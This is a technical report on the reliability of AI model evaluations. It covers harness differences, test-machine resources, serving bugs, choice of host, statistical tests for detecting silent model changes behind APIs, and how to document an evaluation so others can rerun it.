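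*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) compares a provider-neutral Standard harness with a Provider Adapter harness that keeps OpenAI's hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations. The results are for a semi-private set of games and include the total cost of each run, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
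|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, but they come from different effort levels. At the same level, the gap ranges from 36 points at max effort to 80 points at low effort. Reasoning effort made a large difference to the score with the Standard harness and almost none with the Provider Adapter. On the combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

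In the bottom row, reasoning effort was set to "none", so there should be little private reasoning to keep, yet the score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. This suggests that much of the gain comes from how the adapter handles the rest of the conversation. Confirming this would require runs with only one of the two features.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models across developers. This harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets the model decide which notes to keep. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter harness shows how well a model performs with the context management its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now reports and labels both scores.

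OpenAI considers the generic harness a poor test of its models. It says it trains the models to rely on their earlier reasoning and runs them that way in its own products, so an evaluation that discards the reasoning measures a system that ChatGPT users never encounter. It recommends comparing models with evaluations that keep the reasoning and use compaction.

OpenAI's argument is convincing for an evaluator who wants to know what a customer, or an attacker with the same API access, could achieve. It is weaker as a rule for comparing developers, because each company's model would run with a different memory system, and the score would no longer separate the model from the system. The results table in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, illustrates the problem. It puts Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a footnote says that Astra ran with the Responses API harness. TNW's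 *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, still eight times Sol's score. TNW had repeated the mismatched comparison in its own launch coverage.

Provider-side memory also makes an evaluation harder to audit. ARC Prize cannot read the reasoning state that the adapter preserves, so its logs do not contain everything that influenced the model's next move. A second evaluator can repeat the result only while OpenAI offers the same features.

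### The machine the agent works on

An agent's score also depends on the computer that runs its commands. The evaluator normally controls this machine but may not realise how much its memory and processing power affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on TerminalBench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of errors on the test machines, mostly unrelated to the model's ability.

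TerminalBench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. The software that runs each task in an isolated container has one setting for the amount it reserves and another for the limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so even a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. The leaderboard's hosting service let tasks temporarily exceed the recommendation.

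To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six resource settings, from strictly enforced limits to no limits.

| Resource limit | Attempts lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | baseline |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | no clear change from baseline |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points above baseline |

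The middle row suggests that fewer crashes explain only part of the gain, even though errors fell by 5.3 points and the success rate rose by 6 between the first and last rows. Raising the limit to three times the recommendation prevented most of the crashes, but the score hardly changed because most of those attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the limit then reduced errors by only another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every attempt saved from a crash in this step had succeeded, more than half of that rise would remain unexplained.

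The rest came from solutions that need a powerful machine. One task requires fitting a statistical model, and some AI models begin by installing a large collection of data-science software. With a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation. A model that writes the mathematics itself with Python's standard library can succeed on the same machine. Raising the limit therefore shifts the advantage from models that use few resources to models that make good use of large tools, which can change which of two models scores higher.

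Anthropic found the same pattern with its other models, but has not tested other developers' models rigorously. It also varied the memory for 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each. Five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, as expected for tasks that need fewer resources.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the resources reserved for each task and the limit at which the task is killed. The two should be far enough apart to avoid accidental crashes but close enough that scores at the two levels agree within noise. For TerminalBench, a limit of three times the recommended amount met this condition. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless both configurations are documented and match.

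The 3-point figure is a rule of thumb. Scores varied by just under 2 points across moderate resource settings, and Anthropic adds this to ordinary sampling error of 1 to 2 points. At a score near 50%, reducing sampling error to ±2 points takes about 2,400 attempts, so evaluators with fewer attempts need a wider margin. A 3-point margin also doesn't cover the extremes, where the machine alone changed scores by 6 points.

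Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because its API was slower during busy periods. It did not measure this formally, but it suggests spreading runs across different times and days.

Sometimes an evaluator can't run every task. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure issues. CAISI uses a version with 489 problems. A model that solves 330 of OpenAI's 477 problems and would fail the other 23 scores 69.2% on the shorter list and 66.0% on the full one. Evaluators should publish the list of tasks they ran, so that others can compare results on the tasks that two evaluations share.

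### Faults on the developer's own servers

Even the developer, which knows best how to serve its model, can make serving errors. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, so the same model can behave differently depending on the hardware.

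The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic then increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. A user's later requests tended to go to the same server, so a user who reached the wrong one was likely to get poor answers for the rest of the session. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's cloud service. Two evaluators testing the same model on 31 August could therefore have had very different error rates depending on which company's service they used.

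A misconfigured optimisation on the TPU servers caused the second bug. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a reply to an English prompt might include a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The bug affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for four days and Sonnet 4 for just over a week, but only through Anthropic's own API.

The third bug was in the step that selects the most likely tokens before the random draw. In 2024, Anthropic had found that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, because parts of the calculation ran at different precision and gave different answers for which token that was. Anthropic added a workaround, then replaced it in August 2025 with what seemed to be a proper fix. Removing the workaround exposed another fault: a fast approximate method for finding the top tokens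 sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected some requests to two other models.

Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the tests were too noisy. For example, suppose an evaluator makes one attempt at each of 200 tasks, 16% of the attempts reach the wrong servers, and those succeed 50% of the time instead of 65%. The score would fall by 2.4 points, which is less than the standard error of 3.4 points. However, a Thai word in an English sentence is easy to spot in a log of individual replies.

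An outside evaluator would have learned of the problem late. Anthropic announced on 12 September, in its public incident report *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes. The full explanation followed five days later, 43 days after the first bug began. Anyone who had tested Sonnet 4 in that period had to decide whether to repeat the work. The repair also changed the models' behaviour slightly. Anthropic notes that the corrected method may include or exclude different tokens near the top-p cutoff, and that in rare cases users may want to adjust that setting.

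### Choosing a host

An evaluator testing a closed model has to use the developer's API or a cloud company the developer has authorised. For a model with downloadable weights, the evaluator has three options.

| Host | Fidelity to the developer's model | Who receives the questions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's API | usually the best reference, but the developer can change it at any time | the developer | price per token |
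| A third-party host | varies by host, and often poor just after a release | the host, and any aggregator in between | price per token, plus the work of checking the host |
| The evaluator's own servers | depends on the evaluator's skill, but stays fixed | no model provider | hardware and staff time |

A private benchmark loses its value if a developer can train on its questions. Epoch AI says developers' APIs often come with weaker data-security guarantees than third-party ones, so an evaluator with secret questions may have to avoid the developer's API, even though it is the most faithful host. One compromise is to run a public benchmark on both the developer's API and a third-party host, then run the private questions on the third-party host if the scores agree. If the private benchmark uses tools or long answers, the public one should too, or it won't reveal faults in those parts of the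 service.

AISI points out that when people host an open model privately, they send no data back to its provider, and the provider can't change or withdraw the model. This makes self-hosting the best option for repeating an evaluation a year later.

Self-hosting is more affordable when the servers are busy. The 100-turn attempt described earlier, in which the model writes 100,000 tokens and mostly re-reads its own history, would cost about $0.83 at the prices CAISI (2026) lists for DeepSeek V4 Pro, provided the cache works at every turn. A thousand such attempts would cost about $830. If a rented server large enough for the model costs $50 an hour, self-hosting is cheaper only if it finishes all of them in under 17 hours, which requires almost 1,700 output tokens per second. This comparison excludes the time engineers spend on configuration, which in a small evaluation may well cost more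 than the hardware.

CAISI has generally hosted Chinese models itself. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers CAISI's September 2025 tests of three DeepSeek models on 19 benchmarks. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the weights locally, so any political censorship in the answers came from the models and not from a filter on DeepSeek's servers. The choice of host also determines what an evaluation measures. A test through DeepSeek's API would have measured the service its customers use, including any such filter.

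To evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, CAISI rented H200 and B200 GPUs and used the developer's recommended settings, including the one that preserves the model's internal reasoning. It then reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out configuration errors. The check matters because CAISI rated the model less favourably than DeepSeek did. DeepSeek's results put it level with American models about two months old, while CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

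Matching the developer's GPQA-Diamond score makes a gross fault unlikely, but that benchmark uses single questions without tools. A fault in handling tool calls could therefore go undetected and still lower the scores on CAISI's programming and hacking tasks, where DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged. Such a fault would not explain why the model also lagged on a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, so the choice of benchmarks more likely explains the disagreement. Reproducing one of the developer's agent scores as well would have strengthened the case.

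The record for Moonshot AI's Kimi models is less complete. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, but its published results do not state how it served the model and refer readers to the earlier DeepSeek report for the methods. Governments wanted results for Kimi K3 before they could download it. Moonshot AI launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. The two institutes ran only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted, but they gave no details. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, ExploitBench, and has a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, AISI planned fuller tests once the weights were public.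 TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot AI later released the weights.

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 also gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench. CAISI had reported 21.4% earlier that month, with a standard error of 0.9 points, and the joint assessment doesn't explain the difference. The gap is almost three times the earlier standard error, so a change in the setup is a more likely cause than chance. Kimi K3's 32% should therefore be compared with the 24% from the same assessment, which gives a lead of 8 points instead of almost 11.

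## Detecting a change in the model behind an API

When a score changes between two runs, as GLM-5.2's did on ExploitBench, the provider may have changed something even if the evaluator did not. A provider can keep a model's name while replacing the weights, lowering the numerical precision or switching to different software. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as an undisclosed change by the provider that materially affects what users experience. The definition includes new safety filters and new rules for routing requests between models, even if the weights stay the same.

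### What a model name guarantees

Many model names are aliases that the provider points at whichever version it currently recommends. DeepSeek has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has pointed it at several versions of its model. An evaluator who tested "deepseek-chat" twice in that time may have tested two different models.

A snapshot name is safer than an alias because it refers to one fixed version. All nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined had dated or numbered names in their APIs, but only five documented names that customers can pin to a snapshot. Only two published a central list showing which snapshot each alias currently refers to. None gave outsiders a way to check that the model it serves is the one in its evaluation reports, so even customers who use a snapshot name have to trust the developer.

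*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early evidence of drift. It compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's improved. The paper attributes part of the fall to GPT-4 being less likely to reason step by step when asked.

Critics objected that some of the measured drift was a change in answer format. In the programming test, the June version of GPT-4 tended to put formatting marks around its code, and the test failed any answer that did not run exactly as returned. A benchmark score alone cannot show whether a model has become worse at programming or presents its programs differently. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) adds that the two versions were publicly known to be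 different, so the study did not catch a silent update. The study did show how much can change under one product name in three months.

### Comparing two sets of replies

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares replies directly, without an answer key. Because a model's replies vary from one request to the next, the method tests whether two collections of replies could have come from the same model. The test has five steps.

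1. The auditor chooses a set of prompts. The main experiments used 25 openings of Wikipedia passages in five languages, which the model had to continue.
2. The auditor collects reference samples, for example ten replies per prompt. For an open model, these come from a trusted copy of the weights. To find out whether an API has changed, the auditor can use replies saved from the same API at an earlier date.
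3. The auditor collects the same number of replies from the API with the same settings.
4. The auditor calculates a distance between the two collections. The similarity *k* of two replies to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The distance is

   *D* = average *k* within the reference + average *k* within the API's replies − 2 × average *k* between the two.

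If both collections come from the same distribution, *D* is zero on average.
5. The auditor runs a permutation test by pooling all the replies, then repeatedly dividing them at random into two new groups and recalculating *D*. The p-value is the share of random divisions with a distance at least as large as the original one. A small p-value means that a distance that large would rarely arise by chance.

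Suppose an auditor uses a single prompt, "Tomorrow will be", and collects four two-word replies each from the reference model and the API. The reference model returns "mostly sunny" three times and "mostly dry" once. The API returns "rather sunny" three times and "rather dry" once. Within each group, two replies share 1.5 words on average. Between the groups, the first word never matches and the second matches in 10 of 16 pairs, so two replies share 0.625 words on average. The distance is 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 × 0.625 = 1.75.

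Eight replies can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways. Only the real split and the same split with the groups swapped have a distance as large as 1.75, so the p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%. If one of the API's three "rather sunny" replies had been "mostly sunny", the distance would fall to 0.75, ten of the 70 splits would match or exceed it, and the p-value would rise to 14%. Four samples of one prompt are therefore enough to detect only a blatant change, so a real audit combines many prompts.

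With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real change) of 77.4% in an experiment with quantization and watermarking. Watermarking hides a statistical pattern in the text so that the provider can recognise it later. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples. It was much worse at telling a 16-bit copy from a 32-bit one, but few evaluators would worry about that difference.

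Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one provider) in the summer of 2024, covering four Llama models at nine providers. The test flagged 11 of them, and each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 was. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI.

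The test can flag an endpoint even when the provider is honest, because a compression step, a cache that reuses old replies or a bug in the sampling code can each change the output distribution. The test cannot distinguish between these causes.

### One reply per prompt

Requests that repeat the same prompt ten times look unusual, and a provider could treat them differently. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one reply per prompt from the API, and the prompts can be ordinary user questions. The auditor instead samples 100 replies per prompt from a local copy of the model.

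To score each reply, the local model ranks all possible tokens at each position from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the reply's tokens, so a reply made entirely of top-ranked tokens scores zero. The auditor then calculates the share of the 100 local replies that score lower than the API's reply, breaking ties at random. If the API serves the same model, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If it serves a damaged copy that picks unlikely tokens more often, the shares cluster near 1.

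A standard statistic, the Cramér–von Mises statistic, measures how far *n* shares are from an even spread. With the shares in ascending order, *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r<sub>n</sub>*, it is

ω<sup>2</sup> = 1/(12*n*) + Σ ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>2</sup>.

For four prompts with shares of 0.10, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90, ω<sup>2</sup> is 0.02. For shares of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, it is 0.61. By chance, ω<sup>2</sup> exceeds about 0.45 only 5% of the time.

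Zhu and colleagues compared their test with model equality testing, using 100 API requests for each. They averaged each test's power over every level of substitution, from no replies to all replies coming from the altered model. For 4-bit copies of three small models, their test averaged 39%, 64% and 59%, while model equality testing averaged 21%, 63% and 50%. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit copies. For two of the three models, their test's average power was 5%, which is what false alarms alone would produce at the 5% threshold they used.

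Their tests on real APIs also exposed a weakness of comparing text position by position. Model equality testing flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service in every trial because the service dropped the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every later character by one place. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the model in 21% of trials. The missing space did not cause the same error in the rank-based test.

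### A single token

Both tests are too expensive to run every hour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues get more information from each request by using log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. Some APIs return these for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. The auditor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, repeats this ten times and averages the log probability of each candidate token. The test statistic is the average absolute difference between two dates:

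*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a<sub>i</sub>* − *b<sub>i</sub>*|,

where *a<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>i</sub>* are the averages for token *i* on the earlier and later date, and *n* is the number of tokens. If one token moves from −0.50 to −0.62 and another from −1.20 to −1.02, *S* is (0.12 + 0.18)/2 = 0.15. Log probabilities fluctuate slightly between identical requests, as the rounding differences described earlier would suggest, so a permutation test again decides whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

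One token is enough because most changes to a model affect all of its weights. The researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five open models by fine-tuning, removing weights or adding noise. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that an altered model gets a higher test statistic than an unaltered one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
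|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning at about a thousandth of the cost of model equality testing. It was less sensitive to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to the weights.

The researchers then tracked 189 endpoints at ten providers, hourly, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They could not verify these changes. They name four providers that they asked, of which two did not reply and two declined to give details. On average, there were 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year of monitoring. If changes occur at random at that rate, the chance of at least one during a four-week evaluation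 is 6% for one endpoint and 48% for ten.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for APIs that return only text. It uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely, so that the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other, even at temperature zero. A tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then always returns the same token. Each check sends each of five such prompts three times. If the two tokens are exactly tied, the three replies to one prompt agree by chance 25% of the time, but this happens for all five prompts only 0.1% of the time.

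This method reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year, compared with 0.61 for a version of model equality testing at temperature zero at the same cost. Over 23 days, this method found eight lasting changes on 53 inexpensive endpoints. Together AI's public changelog directly confirmed one of them, a redirect of requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model.

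### Running the tests over time

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a service that repeats a test every few hours. It sends 800 short requests, converts the replies into vectors that represent their content, and compares the vectors with a baseline. It adds up the evidence over successive comparisons and declares a change only when the total passes a threshold.

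Repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm. An evaluator who tests once a day with a 5% threshold has a 76% chance of at least one false alarm in 28 days. A threshold of 0.1% lowers that chance to 3% but makes it easier to miss small changes.

In controlled trials, Stability Monitor detected a new model version, a switch of inference software and 8-bit quantization, each at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In November 2025, it monitored Kimi K2 at several hosts and detected no changes at Moonshot AI's own endpoint, while almost every check of DeepInfra's triggered an alarm. In December, an alarm at another host, Parasail, led the company to confirm that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The endpoint had changed, as the alarm indicated, but Parasail's explanation involved no change to the model.

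| Method | Access needed | API requests per check | Sensitivity | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | text, plus trusted or earlier replies | 250 in the main experiments | good for model swaps, mixed for 8-bit quantization | 8% to 14% for the same model on another GPU type; formatting differences |
| Rank-based uniformity test | text, plus a local copy of the model | 100, plus 10,000 local replies | good for 4-bit quantization, poor for 8-bit | 6% to 9% for the same model on another GPU type |
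| Log-probability tracking | log probabilities | 10, one token each | one step of fine-tuning | harmless software and hardware changes |
| Near-tied prompts | text at the lowest temperature | 15, one token each | often one step of fine-tuning | harmless software and hardware changes |
| Stability Monitor | text | 800, a few tokens each | 8-bit quantization, new software | hosts whose replies always fluctuate |

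The GPU figures in the first two rows come from Zhu and colleagues, who used a 5% threshold. The rank-based test stayed closer to that threshold. If an API returns log probabilities, tracking them is the obvious first choice for an evaluator, who can run a slower test when they change.

### Moonshot's test for hosts of Kimi

A developer of open models can also publish the scores that a correct installation should reach. Moonshot AI began with a check of tool calls, described in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*. The larger Kimi Vendor Verifier followed in 2026 with the release of Kimi K2.6.

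In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot AI says that users reported odd benchmark scores after it released K2 Thinking. It traced a significant portion of them to wrong sampling settings. Its API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons, and checks that customers pass the earlier reasoning back. Moonshot later noticed a stark difference between its own API and a third-party one on another benchmark. It tested various hosts and concluded that such differences were widespread.

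The Verifier keeps the same temperature and top-p and runs six checks.

| Check | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Pre-verification | confirm that the host enforces the required settings; a host must pass before the rest begin |
| OCRBench | test image handling in about five minutes |
| MMMU Pro | test how the host prepares varied images for the model |
| AIME 2025 | provoke faults that appear only in long answers, including cache bugs and losses from quantization |
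| K2VV ToolCall | test whether the model calls tools when it should, and in the right format |
| SWE-Bench | test a complete programming agent |

All six tests take about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Outsiders cannot repeat the last test because Moonshot AI has not released its version, which depends on a separate execution environment. For AIME 2025, the Verifier allows 98,304 tokens per answer and averages 32 runs, and Moonshot AI's own API scores 98.4%. A host that cuts answers off early should score noticeably lower.

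The announcement gives scores for Moonshot AI's own API but not for other hosts, so readers cannot tell how large the widespread differences are. The company promises a public leaderboard, but it competes with these hosts for customers, so independent runs of the published checks would be more convincing than its own rankings.

The Verifier measures whether the model still solves problems and uses tools, which is what an evaluator cares about. However, it can miss a small change that log-probability tracking would catch within a day.

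### What the tests can miss

The rank-based test can't be used on closed models because their weights aren't public. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) uses reference samples from other endpoints to estimate what share of requests a reseller of closed models diverts to another model. An evaluator can detect such diversion by using the developer's API as the reference. If the developer changes the model, the evaluator can detect this only by comparing new replies with ones saved before the change.

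Even with an open model, the reference copy may be faulty. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested 305 quantized or 16-bit files from the official library of Ollama, a program for running models locally. Seven of them could hardly write a working program. Five of these seven matched, number for number, the files Patodiya rebuilt from the original weights with the same compression recipe. An auditor using such a file as the reference would pass a host that served the same broken model and flag a host that served a good copy.

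Many APIs also do not return log probabilities. In the survey by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned them. A table from March 2025 in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock among the providers that did not return them. The near-tie method does not need log probabilities, but it failed on two Bedrock endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was not visible.

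Cai and colleagues found that tests based only on output text were unreliable when a provider wanted to conceal a substitution. Classifiers trained to tell quantized models from the originals were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model to identify itself sometimes revealed its family, but almost never its size or precision. Model equality testing failed when only a fifth of the replies came from an 8-bit copy.

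Partial substitution is so hard to see because *D* is a squared distance. If a share ρ of replies comes from another model, the average reply moves only ρ of the way towards that model, so *D* shrinks to ρ<sup>2</sup> of its full value. At 20% substitution, 4% of the distance remains. The effect on a benchmark score is proportional to ρ, so 20% of it remains.

A provider could also recognise likely test requests and handle them more carefully than others. Ordinary-looking prompts make this harder, but Zhu and colleagues have not tested their method against a provider who knows exactly how it works. Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that can prove which software and weights are running. This protection reduced throughput by about 3% on a server handling 64 simultaneous requests, but the provider has to install it and customers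 have to trust the hardware manufacturer.

A detected difference does not show whether the model has become better or worse. When Gao and colleagues compared pairs of endpoints on programming problems, the distance between their replies explained only 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between them. Cai and colleagues found that an 8-bit Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% on a general knowledge benchmark, against 78.2% for the original, a difference small enough for an evaluator to accept. But a stable average can hide a loss in one area. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) reports exploratory evidence that tests aimed at specific risks find declines that overall scores miss.

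### Monitoring an evaluation that lasts weeks

An evaluator needs two fixed sets of probe questions, one to detect that the model has changed and one to measure whether its capability has changed, because no single test does both well. The first set is cheap to run. It consists of the single letter "x" if the API returns log probabilities, or a few prompts whose most likely next tokens are nearly tied if it returns only text. The second set consists of perhaps 40 questions that the model solves about half the time, including some that need long answers and some that need tools. None should come from a private benchmark, since the provider will see them repeatedly.

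Before the evaluation, the evaluator picks a snapshot name instead of an alias and records every setting. The evaluator runs the identity probes at busy and quiet hours for several days to learn how much the replies normally vary on this endpoint. The capability probes need one full run, with, say, ten attempts at each question. The evaluator archives every reply with the time of its request. Publishing this archive with the score gives a second evaluator a reference for the original model, which may no longer exist by then.

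During the evaluation, the evaluator runs the identity probes several times a day, through the same API and with the same settings as the real tasks. Checking only at the start and end would miss a temporary fault such as the routing error at Anthropic, which peaked during a single hour. The evaluator also repeats the capability probes at the midpoint and runs the tasks in random order. If all the hacking tasks ran in the first two weeks and all the programming tasks in the last two, a change halfway through would look like a difference between the two skills.

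**After the last task.** Both sets run once more, so that a change in the final days doesn't go unnoticed.

When the identity probes move, the evaluator should do the following.

1. Repeat them immediately and again at a different time of day. If the shift comes and goes, the provider may be sending requests to servers with different setups.
2. Read the new replies beside the old ones. A missing space or a new refusal message is easy to see and may explain the alarm.
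3. Check the provider's changelog and ask what happened. Parasail gave a useful answer, though other providers have refused to discuss changes.
4. Pause the evaluation and run the capability probes.
5. If the capability probes have moved too, divide the results at the time of the change and repeat a random sample of the tasks completed before it. If they have not, continue, but record the time so that others can divide the results later.

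The capability probes can rule out only large effects of a change. With 400 attempts before the change and 400 after, the difference in scores has a standard error of up to 3.5 points, so a real loss of 3 points would usually go undetected. For a 3-point difference to equal two standard errors, the evaluator would need about 2,200 attempts each time, which may be more than the evaluation contains.

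## Re-running an evaluation and judging whether the result holds

Even with careful monitoring, a score is one evaluator's result. To check it, a second evaluator has to recreate the conditions of the first run, then decide how much the new score can differ before it counts as contradicting the original.

### A record for the second evaluator

Suppose team B from the first section reruns its 200 programming tasks, with five attempts per task and a host that allows longer replies. Its record might look like this (every entry is invented).

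| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | find out whether the model can repair most ordinary bugs unaided |
| Tasks | 200 repairs in 40 programs, five per program; version 1.2, with a list of task names |
| Checkpoint | release of 14 August 2026, with a checksum of the weight files |
| Provider and endpoint | third-party host, chat endpoint, 8-bit weights according to the host; the scaffold sends earlier reasoning back at every turn |
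| Dates | 7 to 18 September 2026, tasks in random order; identity probes four times a day, no alarms |
| Model settings | high reasoning effort, temperature 1, system prompt attached |
| Limits per attempt | 3 million total tokens including cached input, 64,000 tokens per reply, 6 hours; no cap on turns or cost; the model knows its token limit |
| Attempt rules | five attempts per task, one submission each, no feedback; the score is the average over all attempts |
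| Scaffold | exact code version; compaction at 130,000 tokens |
| Test machine | container image; 8 GB of memory reserved, 24 GB limit; no internet |
| Error handling | three retries after a server error, then a fresh attempt; 14 attempts restarted |
| Safeguards | host's filters on; 3 refusals, counted as failures |
| Grading | hidden tests; a person read 100 graded attempts and disagreed with one grade |
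| Interests | the host donated $2,000 of credit and did not see the results in advance |
| Result | 684 of 1,000 attempts succeeded (68.4%); successes listed by task |
| Logs | every prompt, reply, tool result, token count and reason for stopping |

Most published evaluations leave out even the token budget. *EvalCards* (2025) cites earlier studies showing that readers often can't trust published results without reconstructing undocumented choices. Small details can matter. For example, if another team counted the 14 restarted attempts as failures, its score could be up to 1.4 points lower.

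CAISI's draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, asks for several of these items. It advises evaluators to document their settings, track results, look for bugs and consider publishing results for individual test items. It lists the release of transcripts, the full text of each attempt, as an emerging practice. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft in January 2026, describes the practices as voluntary and aims them mainly at technical staff who evaluate AI systems. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft treats the number of attempts per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and use five per task themselves.

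According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), an appendix to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets more general requirements that model evaluations demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result is internally valid if faults in the test do not explain it, and externally valid if it carries over to real conditions. In the example, the entries on errors and grading support internal validity, those on limits, feedback and safeguards help a reader judge external validity, and reproducibility depends on the whole record.

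The entries on purpose and interests follow *What information should AI evaluators share?* from ISED, the Canadian government's department for innovation and industry. ISED also asks evaluators to report confidence intervals in almost every case.

A second evaluator should always grade in the same way as the first. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science allows more freedom with prompts and settings when the aim is to find the best a model can do, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about its ability. The second evaluator can run the evaluation first with the recorded prompt and then with a better one, since changing the prompt in the first rerun would make any difference in the results hard to interpret.

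### Variation between tasks and between attempts

A score varies for two reasons. The model may succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next, and the benchmark could have contained different tasks. For *n* tasks with *K* attempts each, the standard error is

√( *B*/*n* + *W*/(*nK*) ).

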